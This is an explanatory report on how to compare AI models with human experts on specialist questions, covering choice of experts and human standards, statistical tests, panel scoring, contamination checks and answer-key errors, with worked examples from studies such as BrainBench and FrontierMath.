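# Comparing AI models with human experts on specialist questions: study design and statistical tests

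## What a comparison with experts can show

To find out how much a large language model knows about a specialist subject, such as virology or contract law, researchers often put the same questions to the model and to people who work in the subject, then compare the scores. They tend to report simply that the model is better than the experts, level with them, or worse. That conclusion depends on whom they counted as an expert, which questions they asked, and how they combined many people's answers into one number. Different choices can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

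These studies measure how well a model answers, not whether it thinks as people do. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) call a system "human-level" if it matches or exceeds people's accuracy on a task, and "human-like" if its errors and doubts resemble people's. A system can be either without being the other. For example, a model could score as well as a group of pharmacologists while getting quite different questions right.

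### The parts of a comparison

A study of this kind needs a set of questions, an answer key (the answers the researchers count as correct) and a defined group of experts. The experts and the model answer the same questions. The model does so in one or more complete passes, called runs. The researchers then compute scores from the answers. The simplest score is accuracy, which is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions, with unanswered questions counted as incorrect. The experts' measured performance on these questions is the expert baseline.

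The table below shows an invented example that is small enough to check by hand. Five experts and three runs of one model answer ten true-or-false questions. Questions 1 to 5 are about genetics, and questions 6 to 10 are about pharmacology. A 1 means that the answer matches the key.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
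| Expert A (geneticist) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Expert B (geneticist) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Expert C (geneticist) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Expert D (pharmacologist) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Expert E (pharmacologist) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Model, run 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
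| Model, run 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Model, run 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

A 0 means only that an answer differs from the key, and keys can be poor. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks (standard question sets for testing AI) and gave them to 117 people recruited online. On average, participants agreed with the published keys 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, less than guessing would give. Those benchmarks deal with irony, morals and everyday social situations, where a single correct answer may not exist, and Ying and colleagues note that their recommendations may not apply in the same way to tests pitched at the best human experts. Specialist questions usually have firmer answers, but an error in a specialist key lowers the scores of the experts who know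 the right answer.

### Four meanings of "better than experts"

Whether a model beats the experts depends on the human standard, meaning the summary of expert performance that the model's score has to exceed. The model in the table averages 70% over its three runs, which beats the average expert's 60% but not the 80% scored by Expert C, the best of the five.

The model loses by more when the five experts answer as a panel. If the panel gives whatever answer most of its members chose, it is right whenever at least three of them are. That happened on nine questions out of ten, which is more than any single member got right.

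On questions in their own field, the three geneticists gave 11 correct answers out of 15, the same as the model over its three runs. The two pharmacologists answered 8 out of 10 pharmacology questions correctly (80%), compared with 10 out of 15 for the model (67%). The "average expert" score of 60% doesn't show this, because it combines 76% inside people's own fields with 44% outside them.

A developer may use different standards for different tests of the same model. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. For a set of virology questions, Anthropic treats a result as notable if the model reaches the average score of the experts who took the test, which was 22.1%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. For a separate task in modelling biological data, the company had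 results from 57 people at the leading edge of the job market for work combining biology and machine learning, and it set two marks. The lower is the 75th percentile, which separates the top quarter of participants from the rest, and the higher is the top participant's score. A press report that the model "beat the experts" could mean that it passed any of these three marks, which are very different achievements.

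For this reason, reporting guidance asks for details about the human test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests of their models, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important difference between the human test and the model's test. It also asks developers to briefly justify any summary of human scores that is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model. This guards against unequal comparisons, such as a model's best run against the average person. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023), an older guide to testing models with psychological methods, similarly advises specifying which human population serves as the reference. "Experts" is not specific enough, because five geneticists from one laboratory are a different population from five drawn at random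 from a national society.

### Where chance comes in

A second study with the same standard and design would give somewhat different numbers, because the participants, the questions and the model's answers would all vary by chance.

The result depends on which experts take part. Without expert C, the experts' average would have been 55% instead of 60%, and the best expert would have scored 60% instead of 80%. The model, which scored lower than the best expert, would then have beaten every expert in the study.

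The choice of questions also affects the score, though this is easier to overlook. The model missed questions 3 and 10 in all three runs. If the researchers had replaced those two with questions the model always gets right, its average would have been 90%. Running the model a hundred more times on the same ten questions would not have revealed this. On a larger scale, results can depend on which test is used. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent evaluation of an OpenAI model, puts GPT-6.2 Astra about three percentage points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra on a virology test, but below earlier results on a test of molecular biology and on one of highly specialised biological knowledge. Some of that variation is a real difference between subjects and some may be luck, and a single test is not enough to separate the two.

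A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so its answers to the same question can differ between runs. In the table, the runs range from 60%, level with the average expert, to 80%, level with the best one. Setting the model's "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero does not remove all the variation. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, attributes some of what remains to the way a provider's computers process requests in batches, and advises evaluators to put each question to the model several times.

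The modelling task in the Mythos 5.1 card shows how a single attempt can mislead. Anthropic sampled eight attempts, and the model's mean score on predicting measurements was above the 90th percentile of the 57 human participants. One attempt scored above the top participant. A study that sampled only one attempt could have drawn that one and reported that the model beat all 57 people. Anthropic's rule uses the mean, which protects against this error.

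The five experts in the table gave fifty answers, but these provide less evidence about experts than fifty independent answers would, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

### The statistical vocabulary

Statistical methods can estimate how large these chance effects are likely to be. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number. The five experts scored 5, 5, 8, 6 and 6, so their mean is 30 ÷ 5 = 6, or 60%. The standard deviation describes how far individual scores typically lie from the mean. To find it, one squares each score's distance from the mean, adds the squares, divides by one less than the number of scores and takes the square root. Here the squares are 1, 1, 4, 0 and 0, so the standard deviation is √(6 ÷ 4) ≈ 1.22 questions, or about 12 percentage points.

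A mean and standard deviation can show which way people lean and how much they differ, which a single label can't. Ying and colleagues asked people to rate how supportive a remark was on a scale from 0 to 100. The benchmark's key labelled the remark "unsupportive", but the mean rating was 69.4 with a standard deviation of 21.6, so people leaned towards "supportive" and differed widely.

The standard error measures how far the mean would typically move if researchers repeated the study with new people. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, which here is 12.2 ÷ √5 ≈ 5.5 percentage points. Testing more experts shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly the same, because experts still differ from one another.

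A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of these ranges would contain the true mean. For five people, the usual formula is the mean plus or minus 2.78 standard errors (the multiplier falls to about 2 for large groups), which gives roughly 45% to 75%. The model's 70% lies inside that range, so although it scored ten points above the average expert in this study, the data are compatible with a wider population of experts doing just as well on average on these questions.

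The words "on these questions" matter because the interval accounts only for chance in the choice of people. The calculation treats the ten questions and the model's 70% as fixed. Published error bars often have the same limitation, so readers should check which sources of chance they cover. For example, SecureBio bases each model's plotted virology score on at least ten runs of the test. This deals very well with variation between runs, but doesn't account for chance in the choice of questions or experts.

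The null hypothesis is the explanation that a test tries to rule out. In a comparison with experts, it is usually that the model and the experts would have the same accuracy in the long run. For a simpler example, suppose expert C answers eight of ten true-or-false questions correctly, and the null hypothesis is that C tossed a coin for each one. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 56 of them give eight or more correct answers, so the p-value is 56 ÷ 1,024, or 5.5%. People often misread this as the probability that C was guessing, but calculating that probability would also require knowing how plausible guessing was before C took the test.

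That calculation was one-sided because it counted only surprisingly good scores. A two-sided test also counts surprisingly bad ones, here two or fewer correct answers, and the p-value doubles to 10.9%. A one-sided test is suitable if researchers only want to know whether the model is better than the experts, and a two-sided test if they would also report that it is worse. They have to choose before they see the scores, because otherwise they could halve the p-value by picking the direction afterwards. Many fields reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%, and the p-value for C's score is above that threshold with either test. C was also the best of five experts, and if all five had been guessing, the chance that at least one would get eight or more right is about one in four.

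### Why evaluators want expert baselines

According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a human baseline lets one say whether a score of, for example, 10% on a test is strong or poor. A score of 58% on the virology questions is very high compared with the expert average of 22.1%, though it would be a middling mark in a school examination. SecureBio found a similar gap with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about 61% on this test against an expert baseline of 21.6%.

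Those two comparisons use different methods. SecureBio describes its baselines as medians (the middle score when scores are ranked), whereas Anthropic uses an average. SecureBio also leaves out questions that the model refused to answer, so its 61% is closer to precision (correct answers divided by questions answered) than to accuracy. These differences cannot change the conclusion here because the gaps exceed 35 points, but they could if the scores were close.

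Developers also cite expert comparisons when they judge how dangerous a model might be, so these comparisons can affect what a product will do for its users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the strict limits on Claude Fable 5 partly by the model's ability to outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. At the time, requests in areas such as virology and toxicology went to another model, Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

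A question-and-answer comparison measures how well a model answers difficult questions, which is only one part of an expert's work. A model can therefore outscore experts without being able to replace the best of them. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports a virology score more than twice the expert average but still concludes that the model cannot stand in for the small number of world-leading specialists. It cites the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

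There is little official guidance on how to build human baselines. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, wrote a guide for outside evaluators who run automatically graded tests. The guide describes validated human baselines as beneficial when an evaluation compares AI with alternatives, and says they "should themselves be statistically robust", but it gives no procedure for producing them. It also asks evaluators to report standard errors or confidence intervals with their results. It explicitly excludes the interpretation of results and what it calls expert capability assessment, which means judging whether an AI system can do specialised tasks at a professional level. The network may cover such assessment in later publications.

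## Choosing the experts and the human standard

No official procedure exists for building an expert baseline, so researchers must decide for themselves who counts as an expert and which human standard to use. They should make both choices before anyone answers a question.

### Defining the population, then recruiting

The population is the whole group that the conclusion is about, and the participants are a sample of it. A good definition is specific enough for someone outside the study to work out who qualifies. For a virology test, it might be "people with a doctorate in virology or medical microbiology who have worked with viruses in a laboratory during the past three years". This includes a recent doctoral graduate but excludes a professor who left the laboratory for administration ten years ago. If researchers write the definition after recruiting, it can only describe the people who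 replied.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend considering both how much expertise participants should have in the subject and how much experience with the particular task. For example, a clinician may be excellent with patients but not have sat a multiple-choice exam for decades.

The way researchers recruit experts can bias the sample. For example, researchers who ask participants to suggest colleagues tend to get people who trained in the same places. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to disclose anything about recruitment that could bias the sample, such as taking everyone from one research group. There is little evidence on how much the recruitment route matters. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports no clear difference in accuracy between people recruited through advertisements,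 conferences, professional networks or recommendations. But the study had only 76 participants, and just five came through one of the routes, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Many tests are published without a human score. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests that ask questions about images. Only 49 of them gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

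### What credentials and experience predict

The usual markers of expertise are qualifications, years of practice and publications. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether these markers identify people who answer accurately. They ran six workshops with 123 people in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants described their background, then rated how well they and the others in their workshop would do on factual questions about their subject. Participants' self-ratings closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with a correlation of 0.85. More experienced people also got higher ratings.

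The ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Before any discussion, the correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 across the workshops, with negative values meaning that higher-rated people were more accurate. None of the six correlations was statistically significant. Four were negative, as expected, and with 13 to 25 people and five to ten questions per workshop, the samples were too small to rule out a moderate link.

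Other studies suggest that basic training matters more than seniority. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,572 teaching cases that doctors and medical students had solved online. Students were right 55.8% of the time, doctors in specialist training 65.5%, and fully qualified doctors 63.9%. *Human Cognitive Neuroscience as It Is Taught* reports scores of 59% for undergraduates and 74% for both doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on a test of research methods. Nurses and other staff who assess wounds may follow a similar pattern. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, a relevant formal qualification predicted accuracy, but years of work did not.

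Asking people to rate their own expertise helps a little to identify experts. In the research-methods test, self-described experts scored 81%, people who called themselves "sort of" expert scored 75%, and non-experts scored 66%. But self-described non-experts with a first degree in a methods subject scored 86%, more than self-described experts from biology (83%) or psychology (79%). People seem to judge themselves against those around them, so the same rating can reflect different levels of knowledge in different fields.

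Researchers need to record participants' credentials so that readers know whom the human baseline represents. But even many degrees and publications don't show that the participants were the most accurate people available.

### Screening questions

Some screening questions check that participants are paying attention. Cowley and colleagues recommend including a few items that are easy or have an obvious answer, and removing participants who get them wrong. Questions that test competence are harder to justify. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* quizzed participants before they predicted whether published findings would replicate, and the quiz score was not a convincing predictor of their accuracy.

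A competence quiz also changes the population. If 200 virologists apply and 40 pass, the baseline describes virologists who can pass that quiz. Studying this group is legitimate if researchers report the restriction and both numbers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to fix their exclusion rules in advance, track how many of the people they screen take part, and measure competence with a test as well as by self-report. The quiz should use different questions from the main test. Otherwise, lucky guesses would both help people pass the screening and raise the baseline.

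### Subfields and question writers

A specialist may know little about a neighbouring specialty, so the definition of an expert should say how closely participants' specialties must match the questions. The benefit of a close match varies. Barnett and colleagues found that specialists solved 66.3% of cases in their own specialty, while doctors from other fields solved 63.9%. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so there may be no real difference. A close match may matter more on research-level questions than on the teaching cases used in this study.

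Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a mathematics competition held in March 2025. The research group invited about forty strong students and specialists, in eight teams of four or five, to attempt 23 problems from FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test. The advanced problems covered four areas of mathematics, and no team had a specialist in all four. Epoch AI therefore thinks the average team's score is probably somewhat too low.

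People who wrote or reviewed the questions should not take part, because they have seen the answers. Epoch AI had to drop a problem after finding that its author was among the competitors. Cowley and colleagues would exclude the whole research team, since its members have fixed ideas about how to do the task. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments, and a separate group answered them. The second group scored about 20%, and the models scored 14% to 26%. With scores this close, a few participants who already knew some answers could have changed which models beat the experts.

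### BrainBench

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) makes one of the best-known claims that models outperform experts. Each question in its test, BrainBench, pairs a real abstract published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 with an altered version that has the same background and methods but a different result. For example, activity in a brain region might decrease instead of increase. The task is to pick the real abstract, so guessing would score 50% on average. Neuroscientists among the co-authors created 200 of these pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-4 created another 100.

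The team recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter. It removed 31 for failing attention checks, never using the rating sliders or admitting to cheating. The remaining 171 averaged 10.1 years of experience in neuroscience. They included 51 doctoral students, 18 predoctoral students, 43 postdoctoral researchers, 43 academic staff and 12 research scientists. About 40% of the "human experts" were students, so a reader who takes the phrase to mean professors would misunderstand the result.

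Each participant judged six of the human-written pairs and three of the GPT-4 pairs. On the human-written pairs, the experts were right 63.4% of the time. The 15 models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the expert average. The models also outperformed the experts on the GPT-4 pairs, although *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* notes that their lead was smaller there.

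Participants also rated their own expertise on each question. When Luo and colleagues counted only the answers in the top fifth of those ratings, the experts' accuracy rose to 66.2%. The experts gave 1,011 answers in total, so the top fifth contains only about 200, and the standard error of its accuracy is roughly √(0.662 × 0.338 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.3 percentage points. The rise of 2.8 points could easily be due to chance, but the remaining 15-point gap between these answers and the models is much too large to be.

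The models did not answer in words. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. Luo and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate each abstract's perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*), where *p* is the probability of each token.

Suppose a three-token text has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Its perplexity is about 2.5. Replacing the middle token with one that has a probability of 0.05 raises the perplexity to about 4.3. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

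This method shows that the models' probabilities contain information about which results are plausible, but not how often a chatbot would be right if a neuroscientist asked it directly. Luo and colleagues found that versions of the models tuned for conversation did worse than the untuned ones, and they warn that asking in ordinary language may give less reliable judgments.

The human standard in BrainBench is the average expert. The design would not support a claim about the best expert, because each participant answered only six questions. Someone with a 63.4% chance of answering each question correctly has a 6.5% chance of getting all six right, so even if all 171 participants were equally able, about 11 would have perfect scores.

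It also helps to know how hard the average expert is to match. Luo and colleagues trained a very small model, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, entirely on neuroscience papers, and it scored 63%, level with the experts. The questions that are hard for people don't seem to be the same ones that are hard for the larger models. The correlation in question difficulty was only 0.15 between experts and models, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

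### The tropical disease study

*Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's Gemini Ultra with several human standards on the same questions. Each question described a patient's symptoms, location and risk factors, and asked for the most likely disease. The team recruited seven doctors and public health researchers through its own networks. They answered 52 short-answer questions and then 153 multiple-choice questions.

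For each set, the researchers kept the five highest-scoring experts and combined their answers in four ways. The table compares the model with each combination.

| Human standard | Credit for each question | Model on short-answer questions | Model on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | The share of the five experts who were right | Better | Better |
| Majority | Full credit if at least three were right | Better | No significant difference |
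| Any | Full credit if at least one was right | Worse | Worse |
| All | Full credit only if all five were right | Better | Better |

Asiedu and colleagues published all four comparisons, so readers can see how much the result depends on the standard. They also acknowledge that seven people may not represent such a broad subject.

### The bias from keeping the top scorers

Dropping the two lowest scorers makes the experts look better than they are, because a test score is part ability and part luck. Suppose that seven people are equally able and that their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). On average, the highest score will be 1.35 standard deviations above the true mean. The next ones will be at 0.76, 0.35, 0, −0.35, −0.76 and −1.35. The best five therefore average

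(1.35 + 0.76 + 0.35 + 0 − 0.35) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.42 standard deviations above the true mean.

If seven equally skilled experts each have a 50% chance of answering each of 52 questions correctly, the standard deviation of their scores is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 52), or about 6.9 percentage points. Keeping only the best five would add about 2.9 points to the expert average, and reporting only the best one would add more than nine.

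Experts differ in ability, so the two whom Asiedu and colleagues dropped may well have been weaker. If so, the baseline represents the stronger experts rather than the whole group the researchers recruited.

This bias works against the model, so it cannot explain Gemini's wins over the total and majority standards, which might have been larger with all seven experts. The tie with the majority on multiple-choice questions is less certain, because a panel chosen without looking at the scores might have done worse.

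The simplest remedy is to keep everyone who met the entry criteria. Researchers who want a baseline of top performers can choose them on one set of questions and measure them on another, so that lucky guesses in the first set don't count in the second. BrainBench avoided the problem by excluding participants based on attention checks and conduct rather than on scores in the main test.

### How panels change the score

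Combining answers can change the human score far more than this. Suppose that five experts each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 34.6%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 25.9%
- all five: 0.6⁵ = 7.8%

If five experts each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another, a majority will be right 68% of the time. At least one will be right 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), and all five will be right 8% of the time. A model that scores 75% would beat the average expert and the majority, but would fall far below a standard that counts an answer as correct if any expert gets it right.

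The effect of a majority depends on how hard the questions are:

| Accuracy of each expert | Majority of five | At least one | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 92% | 1% |
| 60% | 68% | 99% | 8% |
| 80% | 94% | Over 99% | 33% |

Asiedu and colleagues counted a panel of five experts as correct only when at least three of them were. Under this rule, a panel does worse than an individual when each expert is right less than half the time. On short-answer questions, a real panel might instead adopt its most common answer, so two experts who name the right disease would outvote three who each name a different wrong one.

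Experts' errors are rarely independent, because experts read the same textbooks and find the same questions hard. If five experts who each scored 60% always gave identical answers, the majority, "any" and "all" scores would also be 60%. In the invented example earlier in this report, the panel scored 90% because its members tended to miss different questions.

On BrainBench, a majority vote of five independent experts, each 63.4% accurate, would be right about 74% of the time if every question were equally hard. The models scored 81.4%, so they would probably still have beaten the experts under this tougher standard.

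Barnett and colleagues measured the benefit of pooling doctors' diagnoses. Each doctor listed possible diagnoses in order. The researchers gave the first a weight of 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓, then added up each diagnosis's weights across the group. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. Individuals succeeded in 62.5% of cases and groups of nine in 85.6%. Even pairs of non-specialists reached 77.7% on specialty cases, compared with 66.3% for a single specialist in the relevant field. A model could therefore clearly outperform the average doctor but still fall well short of the combined answers of a few doctors.

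### Why "at least one correct" needs care

A majority vote and Barnett's weighted list both produce an answer when the truth is unknown, but the "any" standard does not. If five doctors suggest five different diseases, someone still has to choose which one to treat. Picking one at random reduces the expected accuracy to that of the average expert. Scoring the panel as correct because one member was right therefore assumes an adviser who always recognises the right answer when the panel includes it.

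The "any" standard also rewards guessing. If five people guess independently, at least one will be right 67% of the time on questions with five options, as in the tropical disease study, and 97% of the time on true-or-false questions.

Counting a panel as correct whenever any member is correct is more reasonable when a correct answer is easy to recognise, such as a computer program that either runs or fails. Experts' own doubts can also help a panel choose between answers. Sehwag and colleagues asked people how predictable each experiment's outcome was without running it. Accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes rated least predictable to about 80% on those rated most predictable. A panel could follow its most confident member, and researchers could score that rule fairly because it doesn't use the answer key.

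A comparison can also be unfair when either the model or the humans get more attempts at each problem. In the FrontierMath competition, the average team solved 19% of the problems, and at least one of the eight teams solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22% with one attempt at each problem, which beat the average team but not the combined score. However, the combined score counts up to eight human attempts at each problem. Epoch AI considers the average too low as a measure of human performance and the combined score too high, and estimates that humans would solve about 20–30% of these problems.

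Extra attempts would have helped a model as well. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes a model that solved 29% of problems with one attempt, 35% with two and 46% with 32, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If its attempts had been independent and every problem equally hard, two attempts would have solved about 50%. The gain was smaller because the model tended to fail on the same problems each time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, on a harder set of problems, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved 13% and together solved 17%.

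A fair comparison gives both sides the same number of attempts and the same rule for choosing among them. For example, researchers can compare a model's most common answer across five runs with the most common answer among five experts, because this rule doesn't use the answer key.

### Matching the standard to the claim

The right standard depends on what the researchers want to say.

| Claim about the model | Suitable human standard | What the study needs |
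|---|---|---|
| It does better than a typical specialist | Mean or median of all eligible participants | A sample that represents the defined population |
| It would rank among the top specialists | A percentile, such as the top 10% | Many experts, each answering enough questions to be ranked |
| It does better than the best specialist tested | The top scorer's result on fresh questions | A second set of questions |
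| It could stand in for a group consultation | Majority or pooled answer | A rule for combining answers, fixed in advance |
| It solves problems that nobody in the group can | At least one correct | Equal numbers of attempts, or a clear statement of the difference |

The "all correct" standard is missing because it is too easy to beat. The human score under it falls as the panel grows, so a researcher could make any model look superhuman by adding more experts. The standard is mainly useful for finding questions on which experts agree.

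When many specialists have taken the same examination, a model's rank among them is more informative than a comparison with their average. *Large language models for neurology* describes a Spanish specialist examination on which GPT-4 scored 81.8% and ranked seventeenth among 120 neurologists. This supports a claim that GPT-4 did better than most of the neurologists, but also shows that some scored higher.

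Researchers should say which human standard they used whenever they quote an expert score. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives an expert score of 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes that the experts themselves identified. *FrontierScience* (2026), an OpenAI paper, gives 70% and cites the same 2023 source. The difference no longer matters for leading models, since GPT-5.2 scored 92%, but a model that scored 68% would be above one of these baselines and below the other two. A comparison that uses the 74% figure should make the same allowance for the model's mistakes.

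## Choosing, checking, assigning and scoring the questions

Even with well-chosen experts, the comparison is misleading if the questions are unrepresentative, the model was trained on them or the answer key is wrong. Researchers also have to decide which expert answers which questions, and who marks the answers that a computer cannot check.

### Drawing questions that represent the field

To support a claim about a whole field, a test needs questions from across that field in sensible proportions. Researchers can list the field's topics, give each a share of the test and draw questions at random within each topic. The shares might come from an examination syllabus or from the mix of cases in a clinic. These can differ considerably, because a syllabus may devote a chapter to a rare disease that doctors seldom see.

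SciPredict, the test of predicting experimental results described earlier, covers 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. Half of its 405 questions are about biology, a quarter about physics and a quarter about chemistry. Microbiology has 36 questions, but polymer chemistry has three and one branch of physics has two, which is too few to measure performance in those subfields. Sehwag and colleagues asked experts to pick recent papers with clear procedures and definite results, and excluded simulations and theory. The total score therefore measures performance on experiments that make good questions, which may differ from a random sample of experiments.

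### Using questions the model has not seen

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the text used to train the model. The model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers, while the experts see the questions for the first time.

One defence against contamination is to write new questions and never publish them. But testing a company's model usually means sending the company the questions, so researchers need an agreement that it will not keep them or train on them. Readers also can't check the answer key if the questions are secret. A compromise is to publish a random half of the questions and keep the rest private. If later models do much better on the published half, contamination is a likely reason.

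Another defence is to use work published after the model's training data ends. Sehwag and colleagues accepted only papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025, and they switched off web search so the models could not look up the results. This protection is temporary, because the team has released all the questions and later models could be trained on both the papers and the test.

A new paper can also repeat an old finding. One SciPredict question was about a ratio measured in collisions between gold nuclei at the STAR particle detector. The expert correctly answered 0.4 and explained that an earlier phase of the same experiment had found about the same value. A model could also have reproduced that earlier result from its training data. Reviewers can catch such cases by checking whether an older paper reveals the answer.

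### Testing public questions for contamination

Many comparisons use public questions, so researchers need ways to check for contamination afterwards. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tried three checks on six models from 2024 and 2025, using MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

They began by searching the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject. They flagged a question if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 71 questions, or 13.8%. In philosophy they flagged six of the nine questions, or 67%, but with so few questions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 93%.

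Finding a question online does not show that a model learned it. Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination adds about four percentage points to MMLU scores, but they calculated this figure by multiplying accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring the effect.

For their next check, they had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions from six subjects. It wrote a paraphrase of each one and an indirect version that described key people or things instead of naming them. A model that understands the subject should do about as well on both versions as on the original.

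| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

The average score fell by seven points on the indirect versions, which is weak evidence of memorisation. If rewording changes whether a model is right on 25 of 100 questions, the standard error of its drop is about five points, so a seven-point drop could easily be due to chance. Averaging over six models reduces this error only partly, because they all answered the same questions. The results by subject also give an average of 66.0% on the original questions and a drop of 11.5 points, which doesn't match the results by model.

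Reddy and Karmakar note that law and ethics had the largest drops, 19.8 points each, and connect this to contamination in related subjects. But none of the six reworded subjects is among the 15 with the most flagged questions. GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, did better on them than on the originals, perhaps because the wording suited it. DeepSeek-R1 scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, possibly because the grading program could not read its answers.

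In the last check, the researchers hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked the model to write it. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14.2% of the time. This is better evidence of memorisation, because understanding the subject is rarely enough to produce the exact wording of a wrong answer. The headline figure from this check, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is much less convincing. It includes partial matches and cases in which a model filled in a missing word from the question, which a good reader can often do from context.

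A rewording check works better if the experts also answer the reworded questions. Suppose a model falls from 80% to 70% on reworded questions while experts fall from 65% to 60%. Harder wording then probably explains half of the model's drop, and memorisation or reliance on familiar phrasing may explain the remaining five points or so.

People should also read every rewording. Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026), in *The LALA Benchmark*, used a model to reword questions about language and literature, and at least two flawed versions passed the automatic checks. One changed a request for a "Miltonic sonnet", a specific poetic form, to a request for a sonnet inspired by Milton. The other came from a question that tested whether models would notice the word "genome" in an altered passage by Kant. The rewording added a question about Kant's theory, which drew attention away from the alteration.

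### Errors in the answer key

If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, somebody who knows every correct answer will score 90%. Errors can also hide differences. On true-or-false questions, a person who is truly right 90% of the time would score

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%,

where the second term counts wrong answers that happen to match a wrong key. A model that is truly right 80% of the time would score 74%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight.

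This calculation assumes that errors in the answer key are unrelated to who is answering. If the key repeats an outdated claim from a textbook, a model that learned from that textbook gains a point and a specialist who knows the newer finding loses one.

Wrong answer keys can put models at a disadvantage when the question writers keep only questions that an existing model gets wrong, which is a common way to make a test difficult. Suppose they draft 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. The model correctly answers 80% of the 950 sound questions, so it misses 190. It matches the wrong key on only 5% of the 50 faulty questions, so it is marked wrong on about 48. The final test has 238 questions, and 20% of them have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the drafts. Other models will tend to lose points on the same questions, since models often find the same questions hard.

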